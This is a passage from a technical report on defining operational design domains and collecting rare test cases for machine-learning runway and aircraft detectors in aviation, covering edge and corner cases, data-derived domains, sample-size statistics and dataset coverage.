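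With more than two parameters, the terms "edge case" and "corner case" also stop matching the geometry. On a three-dimensional box, an edge case lies on a face, and a corner case with exactly two extremes lies on an edge. Counting every point with at least two extremes as a corner case also gives far more classes of corner case than there are vertices. Each of ten parameters can be at its minimum, at its maximum or in between, which gives 3^10, or 59,049, classes of point. One class has no extremes and 20 have exactly one, which leaves 59,028 classes of corner case.

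The frequency formula applies here too once a developer allows a margin around each limit. Suppose the developer samples every parameter uniformly and independently, and sets the margin at 2.5 per cent of the range at each end. Each parameter is then near a limit in 5 per cent of images. With ten parameters, 40 per cent of images have at least one parameter near a limit, and 8.6 per cent have at least two.

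Real ODDs are seldom box-shaped. Kaakai and colleagues draw their example flight envelope as an irregular hexagon, because the speeds an aircraft can fly depend on its altitude. Suppose the runway detector's designers require a detection only if the runway is no farther away than the visibility. This replaces the corner at a distance of 6 kilometres and a visibility of 2 kilometres with a sloping boundary that runs from 2 kilometres on both parameters to 6 kilometres on both.

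A landing 4 kilometres out in 4 kilometres of visibility lies on that boundary, and a slightly greater distance would put it outside the ODD. The obvious classification is edge case, because the landing lies on a single stretch of boundary, but neither way of counting extremes gives that result. Measured against the overall ranges, neither value is at an extreme, so the landing counts as nominal. Measured against the limits that apply at that point, the method that worked well for roll, distance is at its maximum for that visibility and visibility is at its minimum for that distance, so the landing has two extremes and counts as a corner case.

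Some parameters have no extremes. Surface types such as asphalt, concrete and grass have no natural order, unlike the four levels of precipitation, which run from "none" to "heavy". Compass direction has a range of 0 to 360 degrees, but 359 degrees and 1 degree are neighbours. The boundary definition would make an approach due north an edge case only because the scale starts there.

### How the choice of parameters changes the result

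Designers can describe the same landing in several ways, and the landing's category may depend on the description they choose. Changing units, such as from feet to metres, does not change the category as long as designers convert the bins and limits too. Other conversions stretch part of the scale, such as converting visibility from a distance to the rate at which the atmosphere weakens light, which is roughly proportional to 1 divided by that distance.

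If landings are spread evenly over the 18 one-kilometre bins of visibility, no visibility is rare at a threshold of 5 per cent. Dividing the reciprocal of visibility into 18 equal bins instead gives many narrow bins at low visibilities. Each bin below about 5.7 kilometres then holds less than 5 per cent of landings, so 21 per cent of the same landings have a rare visibility.

The boundary definition depends on which quantities the designers limit, though not on bins. The runway detector's ODD allows an aircraft to be up to 3 degrees to either side of the centre line. At 1,000 metres from the threshold, an aircraft at that limit is about 52 metres to the side. If the designers had specified the sideways distance in metres, the limit might have been 314 metres, the equivalent of 3 degrees at 6,000 metres. The same aircraft would then be well inside the range, and its position would be nominal.

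A redundant parameter can turn an edge case into a corner case. If a team lists both visibility and fog density, every landing in thick fog is rare on two parameters instead of one. A team with more overlapping parameters would therefore report more corner cases than another team, even if both had collected the same images and agreed about the weather, the aircraft and the detector.

### Many images for one point in the domain

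A point in the ODD also leaves most of the image undetermined. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and the runway detector's ODD describes it with ten parameters. Two images can have the same values for all ten and show different airports, cloud shapes and tyre marks on the runway. A detector may find the runway in one and miss it in the other.

In the other direction, an image can change without moving any parameter. EASA describes attacks that make small changes to a model's input to cause large changes in its output, and gives the example of someone projecting images onto a runway. The agency treats these adversarial cases as a separate class of adverse conditions, alongside edge and corner cases. It also defines a stable model as one whose output changes by less than a set amount whenever the input changes by less than a set amount:

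‖x′ − x‖ < δ implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here x and x′ are two inputs, f is the model, and δ and ε are the limits on the change in input and output. The condition compares images directly and does not include ODD parameters, so testing the ODD's corners provides no evidence that the condition holds.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, connect the two levels by treating the ODD as a set of images. An image belongs to the set if its recorded conditions, or measurable properties such as brightness, comply with the specification. They note that limits set for the whole system do not always match the limits that matter in the data. They also cite work by Guerin and co-authors, which found that a model can fail on images like those in its training data and succeed on images unlike them. A model may therefore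 fail on an image from a nominal landing and succeed on a corner case.

### When a parameter is missing

The definitions can classify only what the ODD's parameters describe, and those parameters may omit a relevant condition. For example, Kaakai and colleagues place a take-off point at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, but their model receives speed and altitude, not temperature. At that altitude, Mach 0.3 is a true airspeed of about 97 metres per second in standard air and about 102 in air 30 degrees Celsius warmer. The inputs are the same in both cases, so a model that computes a fixed function of them has to give the same response, even if the aircraft needs a different one.

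A monitor that checks the listed parameters against their permitted ranges would raise no alarm either, because both values are within their limits. Kaakai and colleagues regard this as a general property of novelty, because if designers had known which feature to check in flight, they would have made it an ODD parameter and the data would no longer be novel.

Other monitors may do better, depending on the model's inputs. Dario and colleagues distinguish ODD monitoring from out-of-distribution monitoring, which compares inputs with the training data, and from monitoring the model's internal states or outputs for signs that it is behaving abnormally. None of these could separate warm air from standard air in the take-off example, because the model receives the same two numbers in both cases. In a camera image, a missing condition may leave traces, and a monitor that examines pixels could detect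 the blur from a dirty lens.

Kaakai and colleagues also suggest checking whether the model's output is within its permitted range and switching to another function if it is not. This check catches only large errors, because a runway position 30 metres left of the true one would usually be within range. They therefore rely mainly on identifying the parameters that matter thoroughly during development.

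Adding a missing parameter removes the novelty but makes the other problems worse. With p at 5 per cent and independent parameters, going from ten parameters to eleven makes the categories less selective, raising the share of corner cases from 8.6 to 10.2 per cent. It also doubles the number of vertices of a box-shaped ODD to 2,048.

### Deriving the domain from data

Experts usually write the ODD by hand. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) derives it from a description of the planned operation, the OD, and a breakdown of the system into functions. Recording this derivation helps a reviewer see where each parameter came from. Experts find it much harder to write down how the parameters depend on one another, particularly when weather is involved.

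Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from recorded operating conditions instead. Their method merges duplicate records and treats each remaining one as an anchor, a point around which it builds the ODD. A new condition x receives an affinity to each anchor, which is 1 at the anchor itself and falls towards 0 with distance:

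α_i(x) = exp(−½ × Σ_k (x_k − a_ik)² / v_ik)

Here a_ik is the value of parameter k at anchor i, and v_ik controls how far that anchor's influence reaches along the parameter. The method then combines the affinities to all the anchors:

α(x) = 1 − Π_i (1 − α_i(x))

A condition with an affinity of 0.6 to each of two anchors, and almost none to the others, has a combined affinity of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The condition is inside the ODD if this value reaches a threshold ζ. The typical gap between neighbouring anchors determines how far their influence extends, and the influence of isolated anchors extends less far than that of anchors in dense regions. If engineers supply conditions known to be outside the ODD, the method reduces the range of the most influential anchors until the combined affinity at those conditions is low enough. It sets ζ using records held back from the construction, so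 that the probability of wrongly excluding a new record from the same source stays within a chosen limit, such as 10 per cent.

This method can reproduce domains that are not boxes. The usual geometric alternative is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every record. In a synthetic test with a banana-shaped domain, Christensen and colleagues measured each result's overlap with the true domain, defined as the shared area divided by the total area the two cover. The overlap was 0.775 for their method and 0.338 for the convex hull.

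Christensen and colleagues' aviation test used states for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, with no camera images. The vertical system advises an aircraft to climb or descend, and the horizontal system advises it to turn. Each system already had a known ODD, and the researchers compared the derived ODD with it at a million test points. Precision is the share of accepted points that were inside the known ODD, and recall is the share of points inside the known ODD that the method accepted.

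| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used | 4 | 7 |
| Recorded states | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Precision if every point were accepted | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| Precision of the method | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Recall with a 10 per cent exclusion budget | 0.592 | 0.461 |

The method almost never accepted a point outside the known ODD, but it rejected about 41 per cent of the points inside it for the vertical system and 54 per cent for the horizontal one. Christensen and colleagues attribute these rejections to parts of the ODD that the recorded states never reached. In both reference ODDs, each parameter has a fixed range that does not depend on the others, so this comparison does not test whether the method can recover the relationships between parameters that experts find hard to write down.

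A further experiment is more relevant to that question. The researchers removed all states of the vertical system with less than about 300 feet of vertical separation and at most 8 seconds to the closest approach, leaving a hole in the data. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of test points in the hole. The new method accepted 4.2 per cent, or 0.55 per cent when the researchers supplied the removed states as examples of points to reject.

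The results were weaker for a synthetic domain with five parameters and 1,000 anchors. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the derived region wrongly included 86 per cent of the points outside the true domain. Choosing the threshold from held-back records largely corrected this. But at the fixed threshold, changing the setting for the anchors' reach still moved the overlap from below 0.03 to 0.59, and Christensen and colleagues leave to future work a principled way of adjusting this setting for the number of parameters. This gap is serious for a runway detector with ten parameters, and more so for one with fifty.

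The method is also particularly weak on rare cases. The 10 per cent budget applies to the records as a whole, so if landings on snow make up 0.5 per cent of them, a derived ODD could exclude every such landing and stay within the budget. Rare conditions are the most likely to be excluded this way because their anchors tend to be isolated. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge the broader limitation that the derived ODD reflects where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It therefore retains unsafe conditions that appear in the records and omits valid ones that don't.

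Engineers still have to choose which parameters to record. If the records omit temperature, the derived ODD does too, so it still cannot detect warm air. Converting feet to metres does not change the result if the data are first scaled consistently, but replacing visibility with its reciprocal could. In the horizontal system, the method also treats bearings of −179 and +179 degrees as far apart, although they differ by 2 degrees. The method is more useful as a check on an expert's ODD. A low affinity inside the written limits indicates conditions with little data, so engineers can examine those conditions or collect more data.

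### Whether the definitions need to be exact

Engineers use these terms to decide what to test, and a rough guide may be enough for that. If a pilot suggests testing a low sun on a wet runway, the test is useful whether or not the conditions meet a formal definition. Kaakai and colleagues analyse the effects of edge cases and feasible corner cases on a system together, because the high-level effects and the available protections are similar, though they expect the effects to differ for particular models.

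EASA's definition of completeness also leaves room for judgement. It requires a dataset to cover the whole ODD "sufficiently", and the project's own data quality requirements specify what that means. Dario and colleagues argue that developers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. If so, it would be unrealistic to demand an exact boundary around every difficult case, at least for camera images.

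This reply is persuasive for choosing tests, but less so when a developer reports one score for all corner cases. Suppose a detector misses the runway in half of the landings in one difficult condition and makes no other errors. The condition occurs in 1 per cent of landings, all of which count as corner cases. With ten independent parameters, corner cases make up 8.6 per cent of landings, and the detector finds the runway in 94.2 per cent of them. With fifty, they make up 72.1 per cent, and its score rises to 99.3 per cent. The score rises because the extra parameters add landings without errors to the group, which makes the detector's weakness in the difficult condition harder to see.

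Developers can avoid this by using the definitions only to suggest candidates and agreeing with the authority on a list of named conditions before testing. The list would need to state the parameters, bins and thresholds for each condition, and the test report would give a separate result for each. For example, a report that the system found the runway in 180 of 200 landings with the sun below 10 degrees and the runway wet is informative however many other parameters the ODD contains.

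## Why rare examples are scarce and how real ones are collected

A developer needs enough examples of each named condition to report a separate result for it. Recording more ordinary flights is a slow way to get them, because three moderately unusual conditions may coincide so rarely that an airline fleet would need years to record the combination a few hundred times. Developers therefore fly in chosen conditions, stage encounters or search existing recordings, though each method misses some cases.

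### How many approaches a rare combination needs

Suppose the sun is ahead and below 5 degrees on 1 in 20 approaches, the runway has standing water on 1 in 30, and the approach angle is above 4.5 degrees on 1 in 40. These frequencies are invented. If the conditions are independent, the share of approaches on which all three occur is

1/20 × 1/30 × 1/40 = 1/24,000

Collecting 300 examples would then take an average of about 7.2 million recorded approaches, or just over seven years for a fleet that makes a million landings a year. To have a 95 per cent chance of reaching 300, a developer would have to record about 7.9 million approaches.

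The number of examples needed for a test depends on the failure rate that the developer wants to rule out. Let p be the detector's true failure rate in this combination, and count each approach as one trial that ends in success or failure. The probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

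(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact limit, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. This formula also works for small samples and other confidence levels. In the paper's example, if none of seven patients has hearing loss, one can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that the treatment's rate of hearing loss is below 31 per cent.

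The table applies these formulas to the invented combination, with all limits at 95 per cent confidence.

| Aim | Examples needed | Approaches to record |
|---|---|---|
| Record the combination at least once, with 95 per cent probability | 1 | 72,000 |
| Failure rate below 1 in 100, no failures seen | 300 | 7.2 million |
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000, no failures seen | 3,000 | 72 million |
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000, one failure seen | 4,740 | 114 million |
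| Failure rate below 1 in 10,000, no failures seen | 30,000 | 720 million |

A failure rate limit of 1 in 1,000 may be stricter than necessary for this combination, because failures at that rate would affect only 1 in 24 million of all approaches. A safety assessment might therefore allow a higher failure rate in rare conditions than in common ones.

A clean record in ordinary traffic doesn't show that a detector works in a rare combination of flight conditions. By the rule of three, a detector that completed 3,000 ordinary approaches without a failure probably has an overall failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But there is an 88 per cent chance that none of those approaches included the combination, so the detector could fail in it every time without anyone noticing. The rule therefore needs to be applied separately to approaches that include the combination, just as drug-safety specialists apply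 it separately to subgroups such as age groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

These numbers are probably too low, because low sun and standing water on the runway are not independent. If the two coincided only a tenth as often as independence predicts, every number of approaches in the table would be ten times larger.

### Why recordings yield less than the calculation suggests

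#### Images from one approach are not independent

A camera that takes six images per second records 540 during a 90-second approach, but consecutive images are nearly identical, and so are many of the network's errors on them. Balduzzi and colleagues measured this with the integrated autocorrelation time, which is roughly the wait before a new image counts as an independent sample. This time averaged between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds for five of the quantities their network estimates. The 540 images therefore provide about as much information on the average error as 26 to 33 independent ones.

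This calculation subtracts each approach's average error, so it leaves out any error that persists throughout the approach. Balduzzi and colleagues found such an error at one runway, probably because they had too little training data, and excluded that runway when they calculated performance limits. More images of the same approach would not have averaged out the error.

Errors shared by a whole group of images require a different correction. If N images come in groups of m, the effective number of independent images is

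N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between groups. The drone study *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) has 176 sequences, made by rendering each of 22 flight programmes eight times. For the drone's speed towards or away from the camera, ρ is 0.68, so the 176 sequences are worth only about 31 independent ones.

As groups get longer, the effective sample size approaches the number of groups divided by ρ. If ρ were 0.5 for runway images, 40 approaches would provide no more information than 80 independent images, whatever the camera's frame rate. The rule of three should therefore be applied to the number of approaches, with failure defined for a whole approach, such as losing the runway for more than two seconds.

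Even approaches may be too small a unit if many of them use the same runway. *Consensus Capture in Reference-Based UAV Video Stabilization* (2026), a benchmark for drone video, treats each of its 13 sites as one unit because two drones filming the same intersection record the same static scene. A test report for a runway detector should at least state the number of airports and the number of approaches.

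#### Dangerous and unusual conditions are missing

Crews collecting data have to avoid many of the conditions that make an approach hazardous. Balduzzi and colleagues had few images from approaches that were both steep and far off the centre line, or from positions close to the runway with the aircraft pointing well away from it. They attribute both gaps to the danger of flying this way. They also found they needed more training images from poor weather. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) adds that regulation may restrict data collection, and that collecting data outside nominal conditions can be dangerous.

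A condition can be missing from training data even if it isn't dangerous. Chigot and colleagues trained a runway detector on 1,000 real images, all taken in daylight, and tested it at eight other airports. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the detector finds the runway and draws a tight box around it. At the same eight airports, the detector scored 58.6 by day and 15.2 by night.

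#### Labels need people or accurate positions

Balduzzi and colleagues report that a trained annotator needs about 20 seconds per image, so their 200,000 real images represent roughly 1,100 hours of work. Automatic labelling avoids this work by calculating where the runway should appear from the positions of the aircraft and the runway. Chigot and colleagues labelled their real images this way and warn of errors from poor calibration and from clouds that hide a runway labelled as visible. With the 1,024-pixel camera used in earlier examples, a sideways position error of 5 metres moves the label by less than 1 pixel at 6,000 metres, but by about 16 pixels at 280 metres. Bougacha and colleagues found a similar problem with runway databases, whose coordinates are often several metres off.

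Public videos seldom include position data. Ducoffe and colleagues took real landing footage from YouTube, without any information about the aircraft's position relative to the runway. Cappi and colleagues use the time left until landing instead of distance, on the assumption that aircraft land at similar speeds. But 60 seconds before landing, an aircraft with a ground speed of 60 metres per second is 3,600 metres away, and one with a ground speed of 80 metres per second is 4,800 metres away. Under LARD 2.0's limits, the first may roll by up to 15 degrees and the second by up to 30, so using time instead of distance can put an image in the wrong category.

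#### Few real recordings are public

Chigot and colleagues, from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, report that public runway datasets usually contain few or no real images, and Bougacha and colleagues also describe a shortage of open datasets with real aerial images. Chigot and colleagues used a private collection of images from 27 US airports. Developers therefore cannot easily pool their rare cases. Pooling would help most in covering differences between airports, since the private collection contains many similar views of each one. Because of this repetition, Chigot and colleagues used only 1,000 of its images for training.

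### Flying in chosen conditions

A developer would need far fewer than 7.2 million approaches if it arranged the conditions instead of waiting for them. In the invented combination, the crew can choose a steep approach angle and time the approach so that the low sun is ahead of the aircraft. Only the standing water depends on chance, so the combination would occur on about 1 in 30 planned approaches, or on nearly all of them if the crew flew only after heavy rain.

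For the FAA study, Daedalean regularly checked which conditions its data lacked and planned further collection flights accordingly. It fitted rented or partner aircraft with the same cameras as the landing system, because different cameras would have added another difference between the collected images and those in service. An onboard computer saved every image uncompressed, and other sensors could record position and movement. After each flight, the team stored the files permanently with a digital fingerprint so it could trace any training image back to its original recording.

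Three two-hour flights in the Florida test area produced more than 40 approaches and about 20,000 images. Twenty-five of those approaches were to one runway that the demonstration flights later visited, so it was no longer unfamiliar by then.

At that rate, each approach takes about nine minutes of flying, so 300 approaches would take 45 hours. The approaches also need low sun. At a latitude of 45 degrees near an equinox, the sun takes about 28 minutes to rise from the horizon to 5 degrees, which leaves time for three approaches. Collecting 300 would require about 100 mornings or evenings with standing water, and the three approaches from each session would share the same light and puddles.

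A project may also lack the money for test data. Balduzzi and colleagues planned to set aside some recordings as soon as they were collected and leave them unlabelled until the final check of the model. They omitted this test set because the system was still being designed, and they also mention the time and money that a suitable set would take. They estimate that a million images would require 46 hours of flight with a runway in view and six weeks of work by 20 annotators. If errors stay correlated for about three seconds, those images are equivalent to only around 55,000 independent ones.

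Planned flights work well for collecting examples of unusual approach angles, sun positions, runway types and landscapes. They are less suitable for short-lived weather, and crews should not use them for combinations of conditions in which a mistake could cause an accident. They also capture only the conditions that someone thought to request.

### Staging encounters between aircraft

Near-collisions are too rare and dangerous to wait for, so developers stage encounters with enough separation to keep both aircraft safe. The largest public example cited here is Amazon's *Airborne Object Tracking Dataset*, which contains 4,943 sequences of about two minutes each, totalling more than 5.9 million images and 3.3 million labels. More than half of the images show no airborne object, so they are useful for measuring false alarms.

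According to AIcrowd's *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, a competition that used the data, two aircraft with sensors flew straight paths towards planned encounters and repositioned after each one. The planners varied the distance, the angle of approach and the closing speed, which reached 70 metres per second. Half of the distances were between 600 and 2,000 metres. GPS receivers on both aircraft supplied the distance between them, and annotators drew boxes around the objects by hand.

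Because the encounters were staged, dangerous geometry is common in the dataset, and an estimated 55 per cent of planned encounters qualify as potential collisions or close encounters. Other difficult conditions remained rare because the planners could not control them or did not try to. Only 5 per cent of sequences have poor visibility, another 5 per cent contain backlighting, sun flare or overexposure, and all the flights took place in good daylight. The dataset may therefore contain few examples of collision courses in poor visibility, despite its size.

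The distance labels also cover fewer kinds of aircraft than the images do. Birds, balloons and passing aircraft appear in the recordings, but only the planned aircraft have known distances. The published labels identify one helicopter and one aeroplane. A detector could learn the appearance of these two and still miss a glider at the same distance. The organisers reduced another source of false confidence by never splitting sequences from the same day between the training data and the rest. In the competition's main test, they also scored whole encounters, so a long encounter with many similar images did not count more than a short one.

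Daedalean used the same approach for its traffic detector. According to Avionics News' *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Avionics* (2023), by early 2023 the company had 1.2 million images from 500 hours of flight video, including 7,000 encounters with a target aircraft. The aircraft approached each other from different directions and at different heights and speeds. If all 7,000 encounters were independent and a detector missed none of them, its miss rate in such encounters would probably be below about 1 in 2,300.

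Filming from the ground is cheaper. Martin, Riseley and Ford (2021) describe collision data as expensive and technically complex to capture. They published 55,521 images of a fixed-wing aircraft flying towards a stationary camera. Because the camera is stationary, the images don't show the effects of a second aircraft's movement and vibration. They come from only 15 sequences, so even if a detector found the aircraft in every sequence, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 18 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

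### Selecting from existing recordings

If a large archive exists, a developer can search it for rare conditions without looking at every image. The developer can calculate the sun's elevation from the time and place of a recording. An aviation weather report from the nearest station gives visibility and precipitation, and the aircraft's track gives its distance and angle to the runway. The developer selects the recordings that match the desired combination of conditions, checks them by eye and sends only those for annotation.

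At 540 images per approach and 20 seconds per image, annotating only the 300 matching approaches would take 900 hours, compared with 21.6 million hours for all 7.2 million.

The method depends on recordings that keep images and records together. *TartanAviation*, a public dataset, combines 3.1 million images with 661 days of aircraft tracks and 3,374 hours of air traffic control speech. The recordings come from airfields with and without a control tower, and span several months to cover different seasons and weather. A researcher could use the tracks to find unusual traffic patterns and the speech to find approaches that a controller interrupted. The cameras were inside the airport boundary, so the images are better suited to detecting other aircraft than to detecting a runway from the air.

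Weather reports may also miss conditions that the camera recorded. A report can give 10 kilometres of visibility for the airport while fog covers one end of the runway. Few records describe puddles, tyre marks or a dirty lens, so a search by weather and track will not find images that show them. The archive may also contain no images of some conditions.

### Choosing aircraft positions from broadcasts

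Most commercial aircraft regularly broadcast their position through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast). *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection* (Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues, 2021) used these broadcasts to position the camera in synthetic images, so that the dataset would reflect the paths aircraft really fly. The same position data could also be used to select real photographs, though the paper did not do this.

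Researchers took broadcasts from Airbus A320s arriving at Lisbon in January 2021 from OpenSky, a network that archives ADS-B data. To isolate landings, they kept positions within 9 nautical miles of the runway and below 3,000 metres where the aircraft was descending at 2.5 metres per second or faster. They then removed tracks not bound for that runway and points with anomalous heights.

The remaining points went into eight bins, each covering 1 nautical mile of distance. For each bin, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of the aircraft's altitude and its sideways distance from the centre line. They compared three ways of drawing new positions from these data:

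- The continuous method fits smooth curves to the means and standard deviations, then draws each position from a normal distribution whose values depend on the exact distance.
- The discrete method uses one normal distribution for each bin.
- The perturbation method picks a recorded position and moves it at random within a box 40 metres long, wide and high.

Each method supplied 8,000 positions for a flight simulator to render, and a fourth set used recorded positions unchanged. The researchers trained the same kind of detector on each set and tested all four detectors on Lisbon approaches from the following months.

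The detectors performed similarly, with small gains where a method had spread the positions more widely. The methods differed more in the unusual paths they included. In the recorded traffic, some aircraft turned towards the runway late, from one side. The perturbation method reproduced some of these late turns because it started from real positions. The two methods based on normal distributions missed them and placed aircraft on the opposite side, where there had been none. A normal distribution can match the traffic's average and spread but still leave out its rare cases.

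The filters can also remove rare cases. On a 3-degree path, an aircraft descends more slowly than 2.5 metres per second if its ground speed is below about 48 metres per second. An airliner landing into a very strong headwind could fall below that speed, and the filters would then remove an approach that a developer might want.

Lindén and colleagues then tested detectors trained on Lisbon under conditions absent from the training data. Changing the airport lowered accuracy far more than changing the time of day, the clouds or the aircraft's attitude. Accuracy fell sharply at Paris-Orly and almost collapsed at Hamad International in Qatar. Adding airports is therefore much more valuable than matching the flight paths at one airport, at least in simulated images. The researchers suggest transferring the path statistics from one airport to another, which would help where few broadcasts are available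 but would also bring in paths that local terrain may rule out.

The check on real images used ten videos of landings at Stockholm Skavsta. Pre-training on synthetic images before training on real ones raised average precision from 78.5 to 79.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. All ten videos show the same airport, so the detector was tested on a runway that was also in its training data. The experiment cannot show whether the method helps at a new airport or in a rare condition.

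### Recording when the model is uncertain

An aircraft in service encounters far more conditions than a test aircraft, but it cannot easily store every image its camera takes. An uncompressed 12-megapixel colour image takes about 36 megabytes, so a 90-second approach at six images per second takes 19 gigabytes. A million approaches would take 19,000 terabytes. A trigger can reduce the amount stored by saving only the moments when the model seems to be performing poorly and a few seconds before and after.

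One possible trigger uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task from different starting points. All M networks estimate the same quantity from image x, and their disagreement is

D(x) = (1/M) × Σ_m (f_m(x) − f̄(x))²

where f_m(x) is the output of network m and f̄(x) the average of all the outputs. The networks tend to agree on images like those in their training data and to diverge on unfamiliar ones. Balduzzi and colleagues used a related score that combines this disagreement with the noise that each network predicts for its own output. They note that the combined score may flag an image that is merely blurred. Disagreement alone is therefore the better guide to which data to collect, since more training examples may not help with an image that lacks the necessary detail.

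Their system used the score to reject unsuitable inputs in flight, but its mistakes suggest that the score could also help find rare cases. At the chosen threshold, the system wrongly rejected 3.6 per cent of valid images, and the examples they show contain runways that were hard to see, very distant or very close. A recording trigger would need a stricter threshold, because at that rate an average approach of 540 images would set it off about 19 times, and the system would record part of almost every flight.

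Disagreement between the networks does not reveal errors they all share. If none was trained on images of closed runways, they may all report one as usable with high confidence. The score also applied only to the second stage of Daedalean's system, which measures a runway after a detector has found it, so a runway the detector missed would not be scored.

Comparing the detector's output with data from other equipment can catch some of these misses. Balduzzi and colleagues describe using the aircraft's approximate position and a runway database to determine whether a runway could be in view. If one should be visible and the detector reports nothing for several seconds, the system could save the recording. It would also save approaches where cloud hides the runway, so someone would have to separate these from real failures. Triggers based on image brightness or contrast are simpler, but they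 find only the kinds of difficulty their designers chose to measure.

### Incident reports and feedback from service

Incident reports are most useful for finding conditions that nobody listed. A crew might report that reflections from a flooded field looked like a runway, and the developer could add that condition to the ODD or search for similar images. But reports often describe an event without including camera images, so the developer may have to recreate the event in a planned flight or simulation.

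The number of reports is a poor guide to how often an event occurs, because people do not report every event. Crews might file ten reports of glare and two of a dirty lens only because glare is easier to recognise. Drug regulators face the same problem, and their guidance advises against using the rate of voluntary reports to assign a frequency to a side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

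Developers can collect rare images by saving those on which the system seems to fail. During flights, Daedalean's detector sometimes mistook other objects for runways, and the team kept those images to test whether its monitor would reject them. An aircraft in service could save its recording whenever the crew overrides the system or the system's position estimate differs from that of another landing aid. These recordings can capture conditions that no one would think to stage. However, the system must already be flying to collect them, so they can support its first approval only if it first operates without influencing the crew. Otherwise, they can only help improve a later version.

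### Correcting the frequencies

Every selective method makes rare cases more common in the dataset than in service. The distortion is obvious in Amazon's planned encounters, more than half of which were potential collisions or close encounters. It is less obvious when a developer mixes data from several methods and reports one failure rate.

Suppose a test set contains 700 ordinary approaches with 7 failures, and 300 approaches from the 1-in-24,000 combination with 30 failures. The raw failure rate is 37 in 1,000, or 3.7 per cent. To estimate the rate in service, the developer should weight each group by how often it occurs there:

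estimated failure rate = Σ_c π_c × (failures in group c / examples in group c)

Here π_c is the share of service approaches in group c. Measured separately, the ordinary group fails in 1 per cent of approaches and the rare combination in 10 per cent. Because the ordinary group makes up almost all traffic, the weighted estimate is just over 1.0 per cent.

The shares π_c have to come from a source, such as complete traffic and weather records, that was not selected for rare cases. Matching ADS-B tracks with weather reports could show how often steep approaches and heavy rain coincide, even when no camera was running.

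If uncertainty in the model's output triggers recording, retraining the model changes which approaches the aircraft records. A developer can allow for this by also saving a random 1 per cent of the approaches that did not set off the trigger, and counting each of them 100 times when estimating how common a condition is. Suppose that 2,000 of a million approaches set off the trigger, and the system saves all of them along with 9,980 of the others. If standing water appears in 400 of the triggered approaches and 300 of the random ones, its share of the saved approaches is 5.8 per cent. The weighted count is 400 + 300 × 100 = 30,400, or 3.0 per cent of the million.

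The large weights also make the estimate less certain, because a single failure in the random sample counts as 100 failures. Weighting also cannot make up for a condition that the method had no chance of recording. If the crews collecting data never fly steep approaches far from the centre line, the developer has no failure rate for that group to put into the formula, even if traffic records show accurately how often such approaches occur.

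## Finding untested combinations by measuring coverage

Developers who collect rare examples one condition at a time can miss combinations of conditions that nobody thought to request. A coverage measure helps find them by comparing the dataset with the ODD and listing the combinations that are absent. The list depends heavily on how many parameters the measure combines, because a dataset can contain every value of every parameter and still lack most pairs of values.

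### Completeness and representativeness

EASA expects a dataset to be complete and representative. A complete dataset sufficiently covers the whole ODD. In a representative dataset, the key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs in service. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research project called MLEAP, compares these definitions with others. In the standard ISO/IEC 25012, "completeness" means that records have values for all their expected attributes. A spreadsheet of 10,000 summer landings with no empty cells would be complete in that sense, even though it has no landings in snow.

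EASA's two properties conflict when the dataset is limited in size. Suppose snow or ice covers the runway in 0.5 per cent of landings, and a detector finds the runway in 60 per cent of those landings and 99 per cent of the others. The table compares a test set that has the same mix of surface states as landings in service with one that divides its approaches equally among the four surface states.

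| | Matches service | Equal numbers per surface state |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Approaches on snow or ice | 50 | 2,500 |
| Runway found, all approaches | 98.8% | 89.3% |

Only the first score predicts performance in service. But the estimate of 60 per cent on snow could be wrong by about 14 percentage points either way if it comes from 50 independent approaches, and by about 2 points if it comes from 2,500.

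A large enough representative set would also be complete. Collecting 300 approaches on snow this way would take 60,000 landings, which may be feasible, but collecting 300 with the earlier combination of low sun, standing water and a steep approach would take 7.2 million. Developers can instead keep one test set for estimating performance in service and another for rare conditions. If they know how often each condition occurs, they can also weight the second set's results by those frequencies. Either way, they have to decide which combinations the second set should contain.

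### How many combinations there are

Stefani and colleagues note that one approach EASA suggests is to divide the ODD into hypercubes, each combining one bin from every parameter. With ten parameters and five bins each, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, hypercubes. A dataset of 10,000 images could fill at most about 0.1 per cent of them.

Combinatorial testing, or t-way testing, sets a lower target. For any t parameters, every combination of their values must appear in at least one test, whatever values the other parameters take. With d parameters and b bins each, the number of combinations is

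C(d, t) × b^t

where C(d, t) is the number of ways to choose t parameters from d.

| Parameters considered together (t) | Choices of parameters | Combinations for each choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 45 | 25 | 1,125 |
| 3 | 120 | 125 | 15,000 |
| 4 | 210 | 625 | 131,250 |
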